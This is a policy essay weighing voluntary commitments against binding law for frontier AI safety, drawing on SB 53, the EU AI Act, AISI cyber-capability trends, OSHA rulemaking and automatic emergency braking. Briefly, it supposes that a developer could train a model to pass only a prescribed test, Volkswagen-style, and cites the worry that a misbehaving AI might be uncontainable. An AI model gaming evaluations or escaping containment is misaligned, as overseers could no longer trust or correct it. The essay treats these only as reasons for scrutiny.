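# Choosing between voluntary frameworks and binding law for AI safety practices: urgency, technical complexity and independence

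## What voluntary frameworks and binding law are, and the three considerations

AI safety practices are the steps companies take to keep the artificial intelligence systems they build from causing harm. Companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), report incidents, and sometimes let outsiders check the work. Governments care most about the practices of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and can influence those practices in two basic ways. They can encourage a voluntary framework, which is a commitment, code or safety policy that a company adopts without a legal duty to do so and can leave without a legal penalty. Or they can pass binding law, which is a duty in a statute or regulation that a public authority or a court can enforce.

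Many people in the debate want both voluntary frameworks and binding law. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that it was unlikely to give enough protection without government. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, is friendlier to the companies but reaches a similar conclusion. He treats voluntary commitments as the normal first stage of regulation, in which companies find out what works before a legislature writes it into law, and he worries that AI may move too fast for the later stages to arrive in time. Others would go no further than voluntary commitments for now. The Trump administration argues that regulation invites China to overtake the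 United States (Sanger, 2026).

### The range of instruments

"Voluntary" and "binding" are the ends of a range. The order below runs from least to most legal force, but it is approximate, since a reporting duty with an active enforcer can matter more to a company than a general duty under which nobody sues.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
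| Company policy | The company | Its own staff, and outsiders who read what it publishes | Bad publicity |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, often with a government | The signatories, unless the pledge names someone else | Bad publicity, and a higher chance of legislation |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with company experts on its committees | The company, or a certifier it hires | Loss of a certificate, or of customers who ask for one |
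| Standard referred to in law | A legislature writes the duty, an expert or industry body the detail | A regulator | The company must show compliance some other way or face a penalty |
| Reporting duty | A legislature | The office that receives the reports | A fine for silence, lateness or falsehood |
| General duty of care | A legislature or the courts, in broad terms | A court or regulator, often after harm | Damages or a fine |
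| Specific rule | A legislature or regulator | A regulator or prosecutor | A fine, or an order to stop |
| Licence or approval before release | A legislature creates the requirement, a regulator the test | The regulator, in advance | No release, or loss of the licence |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, is a company policy in this sense. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published their own frameworks around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. A company is free to withdraw such a document. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but Wildeford writes that it had removed the commitment by the time of the Paris summit, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Google faced no legal penalty because it had broken no law.

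A joint pledge includes the company's rivals, which matters because a developer that slows down alone for safety gives an advantage to those that don't. Wildeford compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone defects. A joint pledge reduces the pressure to defect only to the extent that signatories trust each other to comply, and it usually gives nobody the power to check whether they do.

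A technical standard is a detailed specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. Standards can supply the detail that pledges tend to lack. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, thinks lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and what standards it would apply. Schruers suggested drawing on the work of ISO and similar organisations to do this.

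When a law refers to a standard, the result is co-regulation, in which the law sets the duty and an industry or standards body supplies the detail under public oversight. The EU's arrangement for general-purpose models comes close to this. The European Commission (2026) describes a binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which most of the relevant providers meet by following a voluntary code of practice. ITPro reported that Meta declined to sign the code, but Meta is still bound by the underlying duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to standards in a much weaker way. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. Under that wording, a developer that had incorporated hardly any could comply by saying so.

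A reporting duty requires a company to tell someone what happened but does not restrict its conduct. Under the California statute, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Such duties are comparatively easy to write. They come too late to prevent the incident being reported, but they may help with the next one.

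A general duty of care requires reasonable conduct and leaves a court or regulator to decide what "reasonable" means. The oldest version is the law of negligence, which already applies to AI companies without any new statute. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a defendant was careless, so voluntary practices can have legal effects that their adopters may not have planned. Wildeford points out that a precaution that began as a promise and spread through the industry can count against a company that skipped it. But a negligence suit normally follows an injury, and compensation is a poor substitute for preventing harms on the scale that worries people about frontier models.

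Specific rules need less interpretation. The EU has banned AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people who haven't consented to it, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Act Round-Up*, 2026). A provider can still dispute whether the ban covers its tool, but it can't defend a banned tool by showing that it was built carefully.

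Under licensing, a company may not act until an official agrees. Sanger gives the examples of drug companies, which cannot approve their own drugs, and Boeing, which cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. From January 2027, nobody covered by the Illinois law may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This requirement resembles licensing, but no official has to find that the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the bill, a release would stay lawful until an official objected.

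### Urgency, technical complexity and independence

Three considerations come up again and again when governments choose among these instruments.

Urgency is how soon serious harm could occur, compared with how long a voluntary framework or a law takes to have effect. A terrible danger thirty years away may therefore be less urgent than a moderate one next spring. A company can start to honour a pledge on the day it signs. Statutes take longer, even after enactment. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but the independent audits it requires begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Urgency therefore probably favours voluntary action for the first few months, but it can also favour law. A company is most likely to abandon a promise when competition is fiercest, which may also be when the danger is greatest, and Wildeford argues that some AI failures could be too large to leave a second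 chance. If so, a pledge that is kept for two years and then abandoned gives less protection than it appeared to.

Technical complexity is how hard it is to state in advance which conduct reduces the risk, and to keep that statement correct as technology changes. It mainly affects the choice between a principle, which states a goal and leaves the method open, and a rule, which prescribes or forbids a specific act. For example, "report within 15 days" works as a rule, but "make the model safe" can only be a principle, at least until somebody knows which steps make a model safe. Those steps may be hard to specify because, according to Anderljung and colleagues, dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly and can be difficult to detect. Legislating badly can also do harm. Wildeford's example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews sometimes take more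 than four years and have stalled clean-energy projects that an environmental law should help.

Independence means that those who write, check and enforce a standard are free from the companies it applies to in appointment, pay and reporting. A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's compliance, may not be independent, because the company may have picked that body and may be paying it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on the panel that Keith covered that lawmakers there are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same gap. Its signatories promise to work with an independent external auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method.

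A duty to test a model before release shows how these considerations can lead to different choices. Suppose a government wants every frontier developer to find out, before releasing a new model, whether it would help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

Urgency is a reason to use a voluntary framework, because if the next model is four months away, a pledge might be in place in time and a statute probably won't be. Technical complexity is a reason to leave the testing method open, whether the government chooses a pledge or a statute. Somebody has to decide which questions to ask, how hard to push a model that refuses to answer, whether to test it with its safeguards switched off, and what result counts as dangerous. A legislature that fixed all of this today could easily be wrong about the models of the year after next.

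The need for independent testing favours binding law. A developer with a launch date has an incentive to conclude that its own model is safe, and an outside tester has a weaker form of the same incentive if the developer can replace it next time. A government needs legal power to guarantee that developers cannot refuse testers access or suppress their results. However, much of the expertise in testing these models is inside the companies that build them, so the examiners with the fewest ties to the industry may also be more likely to miss problems.

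These demands conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the duty: whether the test happens, how it works and who runs it. A government could require the test by statute, leave the method to a technical standard that experts revise every year, and have a public body choose the testers. Setting this up would take time, which leaves the difficult question of what to do about the models that companies release in the meantime.

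### Legal force and precision

Legal force and precision are separate properties, so the table above is not a scale from vague to exact. Legal force is what an authority can do to a company that fails to comply, and precision is how closely the text specifies what the company has to do. A technical standard may specify every step of a procedure without being legally binding.

California's statute is nearly the reverse, with exact thresholds for which companies it covers and much looser safety requirements. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained (or begun to train) a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its security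 for unreleased weights and its use of third parties. The company largely decides the content on each subject, defining its own thresholds and selecting its own mitigations. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the statute appears to allow it to report that none did. It must also send the state summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

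Reasonable arguments support drafting a law this way. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and that the frontier was evolving rapidly. A statute that makes this practice mandatory and lets the frameworks' content change with the technology fits those findings reasonably well. It also gives the companies' commitments some legal force. If a large developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model, which the statute does not require, it must keep that promise and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.

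A commitment can therefore be voluntary to adopt and enforceable once adopted. Ordinary contracts have the same effect. A company that was free to ignore an ISO standard must follow it once it has promised a customer to do so in a contract.

The weakness is that the Californian developer can also rewrite its promise. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the statute does not require anyone else to approve the change. Enforcement can establish whether a company did what it wrote down, but is much less able to establish whether what it wrote down was any good. The arrangement may even encourage companies to write vague promises, since specific ones are easier to break.

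Binding laws also vary in force. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to have a framework. The EU can fine companies that breach its duties on general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Both laws leave companies considerable freedom to choose their methods, but a company's lawyers would not treat them as the same kind of risk.

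### The position in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is not legally enforceable, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that its text leaves open a later move into law. In the EU, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had binding duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Three American states have enacted laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy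 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was still reworking the FRONTIER Act at the start of December. On the panel that Keith covered, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

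## Judging urgency: how soon harm could come and how long rules take

The urgency of a danger depends on how soon it could cause harm and how long rules against it would take to put in place, so a government has to estimate both. A danger four years away is much more urgent if the law against it would take six years than if it would take one.

### How soon harm could come

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how quickly models are improving at cyberattack. It gives them self-contained hacking tasks, estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

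In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend. AISI doesn't know yet whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump.

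The revision makes a large difference over the time it takes to legislate. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, from 16 minutes to about two hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold, to about nine hours. These figures are illustrations, since AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. Still, a legislator who had planned a bill around the November estimate would have had to revise the plan by February.

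These measurements can understate or overstate the danger. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also caps the amount of text a model can process on each task, so the results understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do. But the simulated company networks that AISI uses for longer attacks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank, although AI agents did break into some real companies' systems during tests in 2026. The trend is better evidence of when serious harm becomes possible than of when it will happen.

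Other dangers depend on AI that can do most of what skilled people do. Some forecasters expect such AI before 2030 and others around the middle of the century. Wildeford cites Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, as saying it could be a few years away.

A government can't settle this disagreement about timing before it has to act, but it may not need to. The chance that the danger arrives before a law takes effect matters more than the most likely arrival date. Suppose a minister thinks AI capable of catastrophic harm is probably 20 years away, but sees a one-in-five chance that it arrives within three. A law that takes four years would then have at least a one-in-five chance of coming too late.

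### How long rules take

The evidence on how long rules take is much better. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes binding standards for workplaces, and it issued 58 significant ones between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

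*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher figure from a workshop on lessons for AI standards, where speakers said OSHA's process can take 10 to 12 years. That range describes the slow cases, since a GAO official told a congressional committee that a quarter of OSHA's standards take ten years or more (EHS Today, *GAO Chief*). But GAO's average may be too low, because it counts only the standards OSHA finished. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had not finished a silica standard it had been working on since 1997 or a beryllium standard it had been working on since 2000.

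Much of the delay comes from what OSHA has to prove. Courts require it to show, industry by industry, that compliance is technically and economically feasible. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting worksites, generally only with the employer's permission. If they also want to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. Changing political priorities also interrupt the work.

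Outside pressure speeds up rulemaking. Nine of the 58 standards had a timetable set by Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average. Congress also excused at least three of them from some procedural steps, which may explain part of the speed. But a rule issued quickly can still fail. The fastest standard on GAO's list, an update of permissible exposure limits, took 15 months, and a court later struck down all of it.

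The table shows that AI laws have had very different lead times. Its rows don't all start and end at the same stage, so small differences between them mean little.

| Instrument | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Final rule | 7 years 9 months on average |
| OSHA standards with a timetable from Congress or a court | First public sign of work | Final rule | 4 years 7 months on average |
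| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Proposal of the Act, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025; enforcement powers, August 2026 | 4 years 3 months; 5 years 3 months |
| European technical standards for the AI Act | The Commission's request, May 2023 | Original deadline, April 2025 | 1 year 11 months planned; the standards bodies missed the deadline |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | About 1 year |
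| Illinois's independent audits | Enactment, July 2026 | Audits begin, January 2028 | About 1 year 6 months, plus the time to pass the bill |
| OSHA emergency standards | Discovery of an urgent hazard | Emergency standard | None issued from 1984 until GAO's report in 2012 |

California's one year is much shorter than OSHA's eight, partly because SB 53 mostly made existing company practice compulsory, so the legislature did not have to establish what a good safety framework contains. That count also leaves out an earlier, more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The table overstates how long the EU took to set duties for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal did not include separate duties for these models. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations.

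The European standards show how co-regulation can fall behind its own timetable, because it isn't fully in place until its slowest part is finished. A legislature that sets the date a duty begins can't make a committee of experts agree on the standards by then. If the standards are late, either companies have to comply without the detail or the legislature has to postpone the duty.

Emergency powers are meant to let regulators act quickly, but they can be hard to use before harm occurs. OSHA can issue temporary standards against urgent hazards, but GAO found that it had not done so since 1983 because it struggled to assemble the evidence the statute requires. AI regulators could face the same problem, since evidence about a new danger is likely to be thin at first. The US Transportation Security Administration acted much faster in 2021, but only after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline,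 when it ordered pipeline operators to improve their security within weeks.

A general duty that is already in force needs hardly any lead time. OSHA can enforce the basic requirement that employers keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. In 2009 it enforced this duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, without first spending eight years writing a standard on crowds. Enforcement again came after the harm, but the duty already existed, so a careful employer had a legal reason to prevent the death.

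### Whether urgency favours pledges or law

People who agree that AI safety is urgent can still disagree about whether that favours pledges or binding law. The argument for pledges is partly that they can start sooner, which matters most for the models due in the next few months. Pledges also let a company change its tests as soon as the evidence changes, as AISI did with its own tests within three months. Trying out a practice under a pledge also gives lawmakers some evidence that a later rule wouldn't backfire. If a rule begun today took as long as the average OSHA rule, it would arrive in 2034, when the systems it was written for would be long obsolete.

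The argument for law is that an early start is worth little if competition leads companies to break the pledge just when it is most needed. A pledge can also postpone legislation, since companies can ask for time to show that it works and lawmakers with other priorities can agree. If work on a law starts a year later, the law normally takes effect a year later too.

I think these arguments are more compatible than they look, and the word "urgency" hides it.

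If a binding law will take a long time to make, a government has reason to adopt a voluntary pledge in the meantime, but it also has to start work on the law sooner. It can have both unless the pledge delays the law, so the case for a pledge depends largely on how long that delay would be.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how long a pledge can delay a law before the pledge does more harm than good. Suppose AI would cause expected harm of H a year for five years if nobody acted. A pledge takes effect after 0.25 years and cuts that harm by 30 per cent, while a law takes effect after 2 years and cuts it by 80 per cent.

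- The pledge alone works for 4.75 years and avoids 0.3 × 4.75 = 1.425H.
- The law alone works for 3 years and avoids 0.8 × 3 = 2.4H.
- The pledge followed by the law avoids 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525H before the law arrives and 2.4H afterwards, which makes 2.925H.

Having both the pledge and the law is best, and the pledge contributes 0.525H of the total. But if the pledge delays the law, harm falls by 30 per cent instead of 80 during the delay, so each year of delay adds 0.5H of harm. A delay of 0.525 ÷ 0.5 = 1.05 years cancels the pledge's contribution. If the delay is any longer, the government would have done better to refuse the pledge and go straight to the law.

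The example assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, that each instrument works fully from its first day, that the pledge holds until the law replaces it, and that the law's 80 per cent includes whatever the pledge was achieving. It also leaves out the cost of complying and everything after year five. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pledge alone | Law alone | Pledge, then law | Delay that cancels the pledge's benefit |
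|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.425H | 2.4H | 2.925H | 1.05 years |
| The pledge collapses after one year in effect | 0.3H | 2.4H | 2.7H | 0.375 years |
| Harm rises steadily from zero, with the same 5H in total | 1.50H | 3.36H | 3.60H | 0.52 years |
| The law takes 4 years | 1.425H | 0.8H | 1.925H | None: the pledge alone beats the law alone |

Rising harm is probably the closest of these to what people fear from AI. It halves the time a pledge can delay the law before doing more harm than good, because the early months the pledge covers are the least dangerous. A slow law raises that limit. If the law takes more than about 3.2 years, the pledge alone avoids more harm over the five years than the law alone does. Someone who expects an OSHA-style process should therefore favor pledges much more than someone who expects a process like California's.

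### Automatic emergency braking

The United States has tried both a voluntary pledge and a binding rule for automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the US market pledged to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, with a later deadline for heavier vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by insurers, had negotiated the pledge with them. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) estimated that the pledge would make the technology standard three years sooner than a formal rule. IIHS expected it to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries during those three years.

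Lowy (2016) reported in *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* that safety advocates were unimpressed. Some had petitioned for a binding rule, arguing that nobody could enforce the pledge and that a rule could come sooner, since the technology was already on sale. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, said the long lead time was about saving the companies money. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said the pledge set the performance standard so low that it would save few lives, if any.

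The companies kept the pledge, though many took most of the time available. Only four of the 20 had the system as standard on more than half of their 2017 models, according to NHTSA. By August 2020, ten had passed the target of 95 per cent and five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). All 20 had reached the target by August 2023. General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent in the final year and Porsche from 70 to 96, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The manufacturers reported these figures themselves, but failure was easy to see because the pledge set a number and a date, and outside organisations published each company's progress.

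It is harder to say whether the pledge saved three years. *Automakers, Safety Officials Make Crash-Avoidance Systems Standard by 2022*, a Cars.com article, reports that NHTSA announced in 2007 that it would require electronic stability control by the 2012 model year. A braking rule that moved at the same pace from 2016 would have taken effect around 2021, slightly before the pledge's deadline. NHTSA's eventual braking rule has been far slower, but it also demands far more than the pledge did. The three-year figure is plausible, but it came from an agency announcing its own agreement.

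Ditlow's complaint about performance has held up better. A system could satisfy the pledge by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Yet the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage happen in crashes above 25 mph, according to NHTSA's binding 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The weak systems were still worth having, since IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

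Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule on automatic emergency braking in November 2021. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and to brake for pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year, and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the industry petitioned for changes and won only small ones, and that its trade association went to court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

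On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless the agency finalizes the proposal. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The trade association calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Safety advocates call the extension unnecessary.

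The pledge put a modest system into nearly every new car within seven and a half years. The law requires a much better one, but if the extension goes through, its main deadline will fall almost ten years after Congress's order. This supports using a pledge first. The pledge may also have delayed the law. Congress gave its order more than five years after the pledge, perhaps because the pledge had reduced the pressure to act, but Congress might have been just as slow without it.

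AI developers may find their pledges harder to keep than carmakers do. A carmaker can advertise automatic braking, and its customers benefit directly. If an AI developer spends two extra months testing a model for dangerous capabilities, the product will look the same to most buyers, and rivals will have had two more months to sell theirs.

### The case for waiting

Some people accept that AI could be dangerous but still think governments should wait before legislating. Knowledge about AI is improving quickly, and a law that looks sensible today may look foolish in two years. If a mistake would be hard to undo, it can be worth accepting some of the disadvantages of delay to decide with better information.

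The braking rule supports their case. NHTSA had been testing automatic braking systems since 2010, and in 2024 it concluded from tests on 2019 and 2020 models that much higher performance was practicable. Two years later it cited preliminary tests on 2025 models in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The agency may have given in to the industry, but if it misjudged the technology, it did so with far more experience of it than any legislature has of frontier AI.

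Bad rules can also last a long time. OSHA's standards draw on about 200 industry standards, and GAO found that the vast majority of them had not changed since OSHA first adopted them, despite decades of technical progress. An AI law could similarly keep the testing methods of 2026 in force. Excessive caution also harms people. Wildeford thinks driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers and that strict standards are slowing their introduction.

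The argument against waiting is that it makes sense only if there will still be time to use what is learned. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The state then passed its first dam safety law, which could still protect people near other dams. If an AI failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to pass a law. He adds that a dam usually shows signs of stress before it breaks, whereas a powerful AI system that starts to behave unexpectedly might already be impossible to contain.

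This reply is stronger when laws take a long time to make, because a government that waits for clear evidence must then wait for the law as well. If the evidence appears two years before the harm and the law takes four years, the law will come two years too late, even if the government starts work on it immediately.

Both sides worry about mistakes that can't be undone. A catastrophe is permanent, but legislatures can repeal a bad law and regulators can postpone a rule, as NHTSA is now trying to do before its rule has bound any manufacturer. This difference is a good reason to accept some risk of legislating too early where the possible harm is catastrophic, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would work.

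The case for waiting is therefore strongest for detailed requirements that nobody yet knows how to write well. It is much weaker for the slow preparations that any later law would need, such as hiring technical staff, giving a regulator the power to demand information and requiring companies to report incidents. These steps commit a government to very little, and they produce the knowledge needed to write the detailed requirements.

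## Judging technical complexity: how precise a rule can be

Some safety practices are much easier to write down than others. For example, a deadline for reporting incidents is much easier to state than a good test for dangerous capabilities. A government therefore has to judge how precise it can make each requirement before the precision does harm.

### Rules and principles

A traffic law can set a limit of 60 miles an hour, which is a rule, or it can require people to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. The limit is easy to obey and enforce, but 60 is too fast for an icy bend and too slow for an ambulance. A duty to drive reasonably fits both situations, but a driver may not know what counts as reasonable until a court decides.

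Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe the same trade-off for frontier AI. Under a rule, a company knows what it must do and a regulator can easily check compliance. But rules go out of date, they often cover too much or too little, and companies may comply without thinking about the danger. Principles last longer, and a government can write one before anybody knows what conduct would satisfy it. They also leave companies free to invent better safety measures, which a company has little reason to do if a rule already prescribes the method. But the regulator has to judge each case individually, and a company willing to take risks can interpret the principle loosely.

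Schuett and colleagues think distrust of the companies could favour either rules or principles. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour would probably also look for gaps in a rule. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse the questions in a prescribed test and little else. Distrust is therefore mainly a reason to watch companies closely, whether they are under rules or principles.

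### The costs of writing and applying a requirement

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives an economic account of this choice, based on when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator does it for a principle afterwards, so companies have to predict the answer in the meantime. (Kaplow, like many American lawyers, calls a principle a "standard", which is nearly the opposite of a technical standard, usually a set of detailed instructions.) Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a legislature can enact a very crude rule and courts can develop an intricate test from a one-line principle.

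A rule is usually expensive to write and cheap to apply, while a principle is cheap to write and expensive to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule for testing models costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million each time a regulator and a company apply it to a model. A principle costs $2 million to write, but each decision costs $1 million because the two sides have to argue about what it means. For *n* decisions, the costs in millions are:

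- Rule: 20 + 0.1*n*
- Principle: 2 + *n*

These are equal when 18 = 0.9*n*, so the rule is cheaper above 20 decisions. If the regulator makes 30 decisions a year, the better choice depends on how long the requirement stays current.

| How long the requirement lasts | Decisions | Cost of the rule | Cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 | $21.0 million | $12 million |
| 6 months | 15 | $21.5 million | $17 million |
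| 8 months | 20 | $22.0 million | $22 million |
| 1 year | 30 | $23.0 million | $32 million |
| 3 years | 90 | $29.0 million | $92 million |

The rule is worth writing if it lasts a year but not if it lasts six months. A building code can apply to thousands of houses a year for a decade, so the work of writing it hardly matters. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, so a detailed rule would be used far fewer times before it went out of date. A law that had required testing with AISI's hacking tasks would already be out of date, because those tasks couldn't distinguish Claude Mythos Preview from a much more dangerous model.

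The example assumes that the regulator must start from scratch when a rule goes out of date. If an update cost only $5 million, a rule that needed one after six months would cost $28 million (20 + 5 + 3) over the first year, still less than the principle's $32 million. The case for rules is therefore much stronger when somebody can revise them cheaply.

The case for the rule is weaker if the rule causes expensive mistakes. The rule saves $0.9 million per decision, so if its mistakes cost an average of $0.9 million more per decision than the principle's would, it never pays for itself, however long it lasts. With frontier AI, one mistaken release could conceivably cost far more than any figure in the table.

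### How specific each safety practice can be

Schuett and colleagues offer two sets of questions for making this judgment about a particular requirement. Four of them set an upper limit on how specific it should be:

- **How well do people understand the risks?** A rule aimed at a poorly understood danger may miss it, or may burden companies for nothing.
- **Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risks?** If best practices don't exist yet, a principle is usually safer.
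- **How important is legal certainty?** The more companies need to know in advance what the law permits, the stronger the case for rules.
- **How far do the companies' incentives match the purpose of the law?** If they match well, companies need less instruction. If they don't, the government should prescribe conduct or supervise closely.

The other four help to decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should supply the detail:

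- **How much expertise and information does each of them have?** It also matters how much each could acquire.
- **How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?** Legislation usually takes the longest to change, but a standards body that needs everyone's agreement can be slow too.
- **How far do their incentives match the purpose of the law?** An industry-dominated committee may care too much about compliance costs, and a regulator may care too little about innovation.
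- **Can those higher up oversee those lower down?** A regulator should hesitate to hand over the detail if it couldn't take the job back.

They applied these questions to nine practices that the UK government listed in 2023, before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling: a policy that ties safety measures to a model's abilities | Abstract for now | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies |
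| Model evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model do harm) | Abstract for now | Companies |
| Model reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security controls, including for model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for models |
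| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific, except for newer problems such as AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on the risks of AI | Fairly abstract, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for objectives, companies for methods |
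| Data input controls and audits | Quite abstract for now | Mainly companies, perhaps with recommended practices from standards bodies |

A government can be precise about what companies must disclose, because it is fairly clear what a regulator would want to know. It can't yet be nearly as precise about how to make a model safe. In evaluation, for example, testers have to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show at first, by trying different prompts, giving it tools or training it further. The best technique varies between models, and a developer's own staff know most about what works on theirs. Schuett and colleagues conclude that even voluntary standards on evaluation should stay abstract for now.

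Security is different because government may know more about it than the companies do. National security agencies have long experience defending secrets against foreign spies, which many AI companies lack.

These results are rough, and Schuett and colleagues call their framework a coarse tool. Writing in 2024, they also expected requirements to become more specific as best practices emerged. Rules can also become less specific. American nuclear regulators began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, partly because the rules had been burdensome and had not prevented a serious accident.

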